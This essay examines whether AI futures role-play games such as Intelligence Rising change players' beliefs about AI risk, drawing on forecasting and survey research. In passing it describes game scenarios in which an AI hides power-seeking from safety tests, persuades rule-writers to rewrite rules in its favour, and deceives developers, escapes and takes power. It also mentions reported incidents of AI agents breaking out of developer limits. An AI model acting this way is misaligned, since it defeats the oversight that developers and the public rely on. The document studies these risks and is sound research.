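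The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected, but did not intend to convince anyone that the game's pace was accurate. Avin and colleagues give three other reasons for the fast pace: the politics of 2050 or 2100 are hard to role-play realistically, rapid change makes a more dramatic game, and leaders need to prepare for their decisions if AI does transform the world within decades. They also list the pace among the game's limitations, since experts disagree about timelines.

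The designers of this game deliberately sped up its technology tree. If a survey found that players left with shorter AGI timelines, it would show that the design had worked, but it wouldn't be independent evidence that AGI is near. A player who sees AGI arrive in the fifth turn and moves their own estimate from 2060 to 2040 is responding to a pace the designers chose.

The designers later found, to their chagrin, that the sped-up pace was "surprisingly more accurate". A 2022 forecasting tournament gives this some outside support, since both experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on the benchmark and computing questions that came due in 2024 or 2025. Players who shortened their timelines in 2020 therefore probably moved closer to the truth. But they were in a sense lucky, because the designers had meant to exaggerate the pace. If AI had developed more slowly, the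 same game would have made their forecasts worse.

The rules also affect what players learn about governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments, unless governments act early. They report that companies' progress outpaced governments' planning in most games. The rules made this result likely, though players also contributed by usually not acting sooner when they could have. A player who leaves convinced that regulators can't keep up with AI would find better evidence in the history that inspired the rule. The designers cite cars, which governments took decades to regulate, and social media, which took more than ten years.

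### How far an ending should move a player

Suppose a player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds the player should hold after seeing some evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the catastrophe isn't coming.

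Suppose the game ends with the roll of a die, and AI kills everyone on a roll of one to four. The chance of that ending is two in three whether or not real AI is going to cause a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 4, and the player's estimate should stay at 20 percent, however terrible the ending was. If the player instead learns something that is twice as likely to be true in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 4, and the estimate rises to 33 percent.

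Many games of Intelligence Rising end much like the example with the die. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in nearly every kind of race, a dice roll decided whether humanity survived. Even when all sides had kept an agreement to wait for safe AI, the facilitator typically called for a final roll.

The designers' choice of odds gives players some information. If people who have studied AI for years give a new system only a one-in-three chance of being safe, a player who trusts their judgment could reasonably become more worried. But the odds are an expert opinion, which the designers could have stated in a sentence. The player should count that opinion once and give it the same weight whether the game's world is saved or destroyed after the die roll.

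The player who saw the humans win one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise and the AIs win another played a different scenario each time. In "Plan A", which the humans won, the US government was far more competent and far more worried about AI than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", which the AIs won, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered American dominance of AI unacceptable.

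Someone who had played only "Plan A" might have gone home relieved, or alarmed if they had played only "Optimal China". Neither ending shows how likely real governments are to behave this way, because the scenarios assigned the governments their attitudes. The player learned more by comparing the two. When the United States proposed a pause, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, since it would otherwise probably lose the race. When China wanted a pause, it had nothing to offer an unwilling United States and couldn't win over even economic partners such as Brazil.

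This explanation is plausible, but two games can't confirm it. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time. Another participant thought China could have played more aggressively. The AI player also drew the AI's goals at random.

Some evidence suggests that merely imagining a scenario can change people's estimates. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot experiment with 42 members of an online group interested in AI. About half, chosen at random, first imagined being the US president. In the scenario, advisers told them that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI and recommended an immediate strike, which 38 percent authorized. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. Those who had imagined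 the crisis gave higher estimates for all four, by 5 to 9 percentage points. For example, they put the chance of an agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons at 48 percent, while the other group put it at 39 percent.

The scenario was invented and contained no facts about real American or Chinese policy. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.040 for the four questions combined). If it is real, a few minutes of role-play in a story about a looming war made cooperation seem more likely, which few people would have guessed. The story may have reminded readers that both countries have a strong reason to avoid such a crisis. That would be a sensible reason to change an estimate, and the calculation with the die doesn't account for it.

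### When a game should change someone's mind

The calculation assumes that the player had already thought of every way a catastrophe could happen. Nobody has, so a game can rightly change someone's mind by showing them a possibility they had overlooked.

In "Optimal China", the AI wanted power but respected some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests didn't catch this, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehavior that this AI would have avoided. The player also noticed that an AI could become dangerous through persuasion, even while obeying its written rules. If the people who write the rules rely on its advice, they may gradually rewrite them to suit it. This gives someone who had assumed that an obedient AI must be safe a reason for doubt, and the reason is equally good regardless of the dice rolls. After the game, the player can also investigate whether real companies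 have good tests for power-seeking and persuasion. This player believed that they don't.

Players can add a danger they had overlooked to their earlier estimate. Suppose a player's earlier estimate of 20 percent covered every danger they had thought of, and they now believe the new one has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if none of the others does. Their estimate should rise to 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 24 percent. After watching the new danger destroy the world in the game, a player might feel that the risk has risen by more than that.

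A rule can also make an argument easier to grasp. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often complete the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 80 percent with one team, 64 percent with two and 51 percent with three. A player who had worried only about the leading company could learn from this that each additional developer adds risk, even if every roll went well. The 80 percent figure is invented, and the risk would grow more slowly if companies used similar methods, because their systems would then tend to succeed or fail together.

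Players can also learn from how people behave under rivalry. Few games of Intelligence Rising included an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. In those that did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with significant AI research resources chose to cheat. Because people made this choice, it can be evidence of how real rivals would act, unlike a die roll. If real governments would cheat, players in the same position are probably more likely to cheat too. How much more likely depends on how well role-players' choices predict those of the people they represent.

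### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

The best evidence on this comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) gave people descriptions of six real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their managers and an investment decision at a steel company, and asked them to choose from a short list what had happened. Some used their own judgment, and others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. A third set of people acted out the conflict in groups, and Green counted each group's decision as a forecast.

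In the nurses' dispute, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. If the two sides hadn't agreed within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Eighteen of the 22 groups matched the real settlement.

Critics suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict or had recommended for their methods: an employee's pay grievance, a corporate takeover battle, and a 1975 dispute over the water of the Euphrates that brought Iraq and Syria close to war. Green combined these with the five earlier conflicts in which the opposing sides had interacted.

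| Source of forecast | Correct in six conflicts (%) | Correct in eight conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 27 | 28 |
| People using their own judgment | 28 | 31 |
| Game theorists | 37 | 31 |
| Role-play groups | 64 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the three new conflicts, with 39 percent correct, but the role-play groups got 63 percent. The groups were also more accurate than the game theorists in each of the eight conflicts, even though most of the players were students with no special knowledge of the disputes. However, the groups' accuracy ranged from 90 percent in the water dispute to 29 percent in a protest by Dutch artists.

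Another objection matters more for AI futures games. A critic named Bolton argued that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a student's summary of a commentary by the researcher George Wright. If that is true, part of the forecast comes from whoever writes the roles. Green replied to the commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that their concerns did not threaten the conclusion that role-play predicts such decisions best.

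Green used real conflicts that neutral but informed observers had described. The designers of an AI futures game have to invent most of the situation, including what the AI can do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their game concentrates on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although small startups developed the most innovative AI. Even players who portray the large firms accurately can therefore miss what a startup would do.

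Green's results give some support to using a game to predict whether two governments would accept a particular deal in a particular situation, but not to using one to predict whether a new AI will be misaligned, because that isn't a decision made by parties to a dispute. No one has been able to test how well a person portrays a superintelligent AI, since none exists to compare with.

A long scenario also depends on many decisions in a row. If players had a 62 percent chance of predicting each decision correctly, and the chances were independent, they would get four in a row right only about 15 percent of the time (0.62⁴). The last turn of a game is therefore much weaker evidence than the first, even if the role-play is as good as in Green's studies.

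Green also measured only what the groups decided. In a commentary, Wright still considered it an open question whether playing a conflict almost to its end makes individual players better at predicting what will really happen. That is the question that matters for players' beliefs, and in at least one reported case players learned nothing from an accurate game. When New Zealand split up its electricity generators in 1999, executives at the company Contact Energy role-played the managers of competing firms. They behaved so differently in the role-play from how they believed the market worked that they ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future", and the company was worse off for ignoring it. This is one manager's recollection of one accurate role-play, but it shows that a game can fail by changing players' beliefs too little.

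### Pressures on players' answers

Faulty memory, a wish to please the organizer, pressure from other players, or the emotion of a bad ending may distort players' answers, even if the game contains good evidence. A matched survey fully removes only the memory problem, because the organizer has each player's earlier answer on paper.

Without that answer, errors of memory can make a change look too small or too large. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high school students changed their views on school busing after a discussion with a persuasive peer. They then remembered their old views as being much closer to their new ones than they really were. Players who did this after a game would report no change when there had been one. In 1984, Michael Conway and Michael Ross found the opposite error among university students who had taken a study skills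 course. The students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, and so believed they had improved. Players who expect a game to make them more aware of AI risk might likewise remember having been more complacent than they were.

A demand effect is a change in answers caused by players sensing what the organizer hopes to hear. It is a particular concern when the designer also runs the game and the survey. The same concern applies to the matched survey by Kestin and Soares, which was about a talk, not a game, because the speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

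The audience's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 chose the same range again. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to give higher estimates. They also acknowledge that anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't eliminate it.

Sixty percent of people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern could arise because newcomers learned the most from the talk or because people without firm opinions are the easiest to pressure. Kestin and Soares treat the audience's rising confidence as further evidence that beliefs really changed, but this evidence is weak because someone who wanted to agree with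 the speaker could also report more confidence.

Research on other subjects suggests that demand effects may often be small. In 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson reported survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some participants what the researchers expected to find did not change the results. However, these people answered online and never met the researchers. Players of an AI futures game have spent an afternoon with the facilitator, may like that person, and may suspect that the facilitator can tell which of ten forms is theirs. An outside team could reduce the pressure by collecting the forms and promising that the facilitator will see only totals.

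Pressure from other players is strongest in the debrief. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. About a third of the people's answers followed the group, but far fewer did when people wrote their answers privately. Opinions about AI are much less certain than the length of a line, so a player who hears several others say that the game terrified them may find it awkward to say that it seemed far-fetched.

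Answering privately removes the awkwardness, but the other players may still have changed someone's mind. An organizer could measure this by asking the same question before the game, after play, and after the debrief. If the average estimate went from 20 to 22 to 29 percent, most of the increase came during the debrief, and a discussion without a game might have worked nearly as well. If players fill in only one form after the game, they should do it before the debrief, so that their answers at least show what they thought before hearing everyone else's conclusions.

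Emotion is harder to remove, because frightened players may sincerely believe the higher risk estimates they give. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that people who read a sad account of one person's death gave higher estimates of how often people die from many other causes, including unrelated ones. An organizer could check for a similar effect by also asking players about a danger unrelated to the game, such as a huge volcanic eruption. If players become more worried about volcanoes too, some of their new concern about AI probably comes from their mood.

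The final die roll provides an even better test. Among tables that face the same odds, it assigns good and bad endings at random. The result is not evidence about real AI, so both groups should give the same answers on average. If players who saw humanity die give higher risk estimates, the difference measures how much the ending swayed them. This test would take many games, because everyone at a table sees the same ending. With 20 tables per ending, the organizer would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the tables' average answers.

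A player's role could also influence their opinions after the game. Green describes an experiment in which people learned which side of a legal dispute they would represent, then all read the same material about it. Each side interpreted the material in its own favor, and the two sides gave different estimates of a fair judgment. Similarly, someone who has defended an AI company for four hours might leave more sympathetic to AI companies. An organizer who assigns roles at random could test for this by comparing the answers of people who played companies with those of people who played governments.

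### Whether a change lasts

A survey on the day of the game can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from a brief reaction. Fear and the wish to please the facilitator should weaken once players are back at work, while a player who understood a new argument could still find it convincing a month later. A follow-up after several weeks would help distinguish the two, particularly if players also explained their estimates. As of December 2026, searches have found no published follow-up of this kind from any AI futures game. Kestin and Soares also surveyed their audience only on the day of the talk.

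A change in a player's estimate can fade because the first reaction was mistaken or because the player forgot a good argument. Suppose a player raises their estimate from 20 to 24 percent because of a danger they had overlooked, and is back at 20 percent two months later. The return is reasonable if the player has since learned that companies test for this danger, but the estimate has become less accurate if the player has forgotten what the danger was. The numbers are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing why the estimate fell.

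News about AI makes a follow-up survey difficult to interpret without a control group. If players of Intelligence Rising had taken one survey in October 2022 and another in January 2023, ChatGPT would have come out between the two. Players who expected AGI sooner in the second survey might have changed their minds because of the game, because of ChatGPT, or because the game had prepared them to take ChatGPT seriously.

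In this invented example, the organizer also surveys people who are still waiting to play. Everyone estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a major AI accident is in the news during the six weeks after the game.

| Group | Before the game (%) | Same day (%) | Six weeks later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 20 | 28 | 29 |
| People waiting to play | 20 | 20 | 26 |

The game's estimated effect fell from eight points on the first day to three points six weeks later. Players' estimates were still about nine points higher than before the game, but the news had pushed everyone's estimates up, and those of people still waiting to play had risen by six points over the same period. An organizer who surveyed only the players would attribute their whole increase to the game and conclude that the effect had lasted. Reassuring news could cause the opposite mistake by making a lasting effect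 look as though it had disappeared.

The comparison also accounts for changes the game makes in how players respond to news. If players follow AI more closely after a game and become more worried by what they read, the game is partly responsible, and the difference between the two groups includes that effect.

The comparison works only if nobody on the waiting list plays until the follow-up is over and both groups keep answering. Players who were impressed by the game are probably more willing to fill in another form six weeks later. The organizer can check for this by looking at everyone's answers from the first day. If the people who later stopped replying had changed their estimates less than the others, the follow-up will probably make the game's lasting effect look larger than it is.

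## Who plays, and whether others would respond alike

Most people who play AI futures games already know something about AI risk, and many work on it. A good survey could show how much a game changes these people's beliefs, but the same game might affect a member of parliament or a retired teacher very differently.

### Who has played Intelligence Rising

At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. They made up more than half of the players in at least 25 games.

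All five conference games took place at events run for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often treat AI risk as a priority. These games were much larger than the rest, so they probably included between about a fifth and a half of all players.

Other groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, which kept it within circles already interested in AI. Twenty-one games took place in the UK and seven in the United States, and eight were fully remote. Players tended to be young, educated and affluent, and to come from Europe or North America. The groups included seven university courses, six student groups, seven think tanks or charities and four AI companies. Two were insurance companies, which were probably the most like ordinary employers.

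Gruetzemacher and colleagues see the players' expertise as an advantage because it makes their moves more realistic. That is a good reason to invite experts to a game that explores possible futures. But people who have never thought about the subject have the most to learn from a game meant to raise awareness, and the facilitators rarely had a group made up entirely of such people.

Some players may not have chosen to play. Existing groups arranged the sessions outside the conferences, so a student might have come only because the game was on the timetable. A compulsory course would be a good place to run a survey, since it would include people who would not have signed up.

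Other organizers have also chosen specialists, such as RAND's officials and analysts or the animal advocates in Warsaw. The students and staff who played in Amsterdam may have been closer to newcomers.

### What likely players already believe

Two surveys from 2026 suggest what people like these believe before they play. In one, from February, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave estimates ahead of a summit on existential risk and agreed to make them public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25 percent. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving was 2033.

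The other survey covers people more like RAND's players. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 American national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked in the US government or still did. The respondents' median best guess for when AGI would arrive was 2032. A majority put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent, though 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050.

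The two groups therefore expect AGI at about the same time but seem to disagree a lot about extinction. Some of the gap comes from wording, since the first group's question also covered disempowerment and causes other than AI. A game in which AGI arrives around 2030 would probably surprise neither group, so it might not change their timelines much. It could do more to change the practitioners' estimates of extinction.

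The security practitioners are not typical officials either. The researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. They acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people interested in AI risk. Of the respondents, 93 percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who have never worked on AI might have quite different views.

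These figures can't replace a survey of the players before a game, because the players could have differed from the respondents all along, and news could have changed their views since. Mauro (2026) points out in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the practitioners answered between April 30 and July 15, 2026, just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Players who gave higher estimates that autumn might have been reacting to the break-in rather than to the game.

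Survey results can also change as people repeat them. In Mauro's account of the launch event, one of the survey's own researchers says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But the median respondent put the probability at 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Someone who heard only the researcher's description would think a game could hardly make these people more worried.

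### How selection can hide or exaggerate an effect

Self-selection is the difference between the people who choose or are invited to play and the population a claim is about. It can make a game look more or less powerful than it is, depending on who plays.

A game's average effect on volunteers can differ from the effect it would have if everyone played. Suppose that a company has 1,000 employees. The game wouldn't change the risk estimates of the 100 who are already alarmed about AI. It would raise the estimates of 300 curious employees by 10 points on average, and those of the other 600, who have little interest, by 2 points. The average rise would be 4.2 points if everyone played, zero if only alarmed employees signed up, and 10 points if only curious ones did. Choosing at random which volunteers play first doesn't solve this problem, because everyone in the comparison is still a volunteer.

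The alarmed employees might not change their answers because of a ceiling effect, in which first answers are so high that the scale leaves little room for an increase. In the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, for example, 93 percent of respondents agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 percent agreed afterward. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73 to 85 percent, or by about 11 people. Only about 24 people had answered below "strongly agree" before the event, so this was nearly half the largest possible increase.

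The same thing can happen at the bottom of a scale. The lowest range on the Harvard form for the probability of catastrophe was "under 5 percent". A person whose estimate rose fortyfold, from 0.1 to 4 percent, would have ticked the same box both times. This would be a serious problem in a survey of officials like the security practitioners, most of whom put the probability of extinction below 1 percent.

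Policy preferences can have a ceiling too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who answered both questions with a figure, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. A game that made that 61 percent more worried might not change what they want from the government, because they already considered the risk too high.

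Settled views also reduce the effect. A safety researcher may have plenty of room to move on the scale but have already heard every argument in the game. Receptiveness increases the effect. Someone who gives up an evening to play a game about AI catastrophe may already suspect that they should be more worried, and may need little persuasion.

### A talk at Harvard

The closest measured comparison for a game is Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience at Soares's own talk at Harvard in March 2026. The event, including discussion, took about an hour. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89.

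Half of these people worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was already 50 percent. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median among 1,321 AI researchers was 5 percent. The researchers weren't asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys. But much of the tenfold difference probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

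The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, about three times as much as the mean. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges. With 89 people, the median is the midpoint of the 45th answer, counting from least to most worried. That answer was 40–60 percent before the event and 60–80 percent after it, so the median could rise 20 points even though most people chose the same range both times.

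The average also hides big differences between people who knew a lot about the subject and people who didn't.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up (%) | Moved down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

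One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject, and moved up.

The result for newcomers is hard to explain by chance. Nine of the 15 changed their answers, and all nine moved up. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, the probability of that would be 1 in 512. Only two experts changed their answers, so their result could easily be due to chance.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only in the second survey, so the answers may partly reflect how people reacted to the talk. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might decide that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone who had heard nothing new might feel like an expert. The differences between the groups would then look larger than they were. Asking in the first survey would have avoided this problem.

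Before the event, people who knew a lot and people who knew a little gave similar risk estimates. Afterward, those who had known less tended to be more worried than the others. They may have learned something the others had already taken into account. They may also have been reacting to one side's strongest argument, and might become less worried as they heard more replies to it.

These figures give a rough idea of how the talk might have affected other audiences, assuming people at each level of familiarity responded as they did at Harvard. In an audience like some of the groups that have played Intelligence Rising, with 20 percent moderately familiar with the arguments, 50 percent very familiar and 30 percent experts, the average estimate would rise by only about 2 points. In an audience where 80 percent knew a little and the rest a moderate amount, it would rise by almost 12. An organizer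 who compared the two averages might conclude that the second talk was five times as good, even though only the audience differed.

This calculation corrects for familiarity but not for the choice to attend. The 15 newcomers at Harvard chose to spend their free time at a public lecture on extinction. Fifteen newcomers sent by an insurance company might know just as little but be much harder to persuade.

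### Missing answers and unsteady answers

At Harvard, 129 people completed the first survey, but 40 of them had no matched second survey. If these 40 changed their minds less than the others, or in the opposite direction, the published average change is too high.

If none of the 40 missing people changed their estimates, the average rise among all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. For the rise to disappear, the 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average. That seems unlikely, since only 6 of the 89 matched people lowered theirs at all. Dropout may therefore have made the effect look somewhat larger, but it probably didn't create it.

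A different problem arises when organizers single out players by their first answers. People's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next, even if nothing has happened to change their minds. Someone who gives an unusually low answer has often answered lower than they normally would, so their next answer tends to be higher. This is regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between two sets of answers from the same people, and the average and spread of answers stay the same, then on average

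second answer = group mean + r × (first answer − group mean)

Suppose the mean risk estimate in a company is 20 percent, r is 0.8, and an organizer invites only employees who answered 5 percent. Their expected second answer is 20 + 0.8 × (5 − 20) = 8 percent, so these skeptics would seem 3 points more worried even if the game had no effect. Among employees who first answered 60 percent, the average answer would fall to 52 percent, and they might seem reassured.

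When everyone plays and answers twice, these movements roughly cancel out in the average. They mislead when an organizer recruits skeptics on the basis of a survey, or reports afterward that "the skeptics moved most". To correct for this, the organizer can use the first survey only to choose players and ask them again just before the game, or compare the players with equally skeptical people who don't play.

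Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation for the differences at Harvard. Kestin and Soares grouped people by familiarity, and the groups started with similar estimates, so regression gave no reason to expect newcomers' estimates to rise while experts' fell. People's first estimates also didn't significantly predict who would change their answers.

### Eight weeks of debate

Newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points in an hour at Harvard, but many hours of serious argument did not have a large effect in another group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute held in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were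 all experts in the field, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder.

The participants read, forecast and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason for their changes.

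Nearly all the movement in percentage points was on the concerned side, but the two groups moved by similar amounts in odds. The skeptics' odds rose by about a fifth, and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. Some of this movement may have been regression to the mean, because the organizers had recruited people for their strongly opposed views and had no comparison group.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the participants hadn't simply failed to listen. The groups differed in what they would accept as evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted real demonstrations, such as an independent test showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

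An AI futures game would probably have trouble persuading these skeptics. It can make a chain of theoretical steps vivid by showing an AI that deceives its developers, escapes and takes power, but the story is still invented. Real events might persuade them more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list several incidents from July and August 2026 in which AI models broke through the limits their developers had set and acted against real systems. The skeptics made their forecasts three years earlier, and some may have changed them since.

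The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected it in 2045. A game that compresses the story into a few years might persuade a skeptic that the danger will come sooner. Their risk estimate for 2100 would then rise even if they thought AI no more dangerous overall, so a survey should ask about more than one date.

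Rosenberg and colleagues also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. This may be an advantage of playing with colleagues. A superforecaster who wouldn't be persuaded by a game might be persuaded by seeing several other superforecasters take it seriously, though no one has tested this.

### Five minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a much briefer exposure to arguments on AI experts. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. Respondents rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a text for less than five minutes. The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth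 was a news article about AI that did not discuss AGI or extinction.

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading to the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, so the study could reliably detect only large effects. People who disliked a text may also have been more likely to quit, which could have hidden some negative reactions.

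These experts knew a lot about AI but often little about the arguments for worrying about it. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Many were therefore new to the arguments, like the 15 people at Harvard, yet their views hardly changed. They may have resisted because they could judge the technical claims for themselves. One complained that the reading relied on naive extrapolation from a graph, and a machine-learning engineer could raise the same objection to the technology tree in Intelligence Rising. But the difference could also be due to how the studies were run. The experts answered an email and read a short text, which is much less exposure than the hour with a persuasive speaker that the Harvard group chose to attend.

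Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety were also less concerned, and suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. If so, a game that explained the ideas could make skeptical experts more worried. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, which could produce the same pattern. The correlations were also weak. For example, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23.

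### What a game would have to add

None of these studies included a game, but their results can be compared with a game's. If newcomers raised their risk estimates by 12 points after four hours of Intelligence Rising, the game would have had the same effect as the Harvard talk but taken about four times as long. It might still be worth the extra time if the change lasted longer or players learned things that a talk doesn't teach. The 12-point rise alone wouldn't be evidence that playing a role had added anything to listening to an expert.

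A smaller rise could be more impressive among AI safety researchers. Judging by the Harvard figures, a talk would probably change their average estimate very little, so a rise of 8 points after a game would need some other explanation. The game might have shown them a danger they had overlooked, or they might only be reacting to the ending. The organizer would need to ask them which.

The most useful players for a test would be people who know little about AI risk and didn't volunteer, such as all the new recruits in a government department. An organizer could randomly assign them to a game or a talk. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 63 people per group, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 175. Both numbers would have to be larger to allow for players who share a table.
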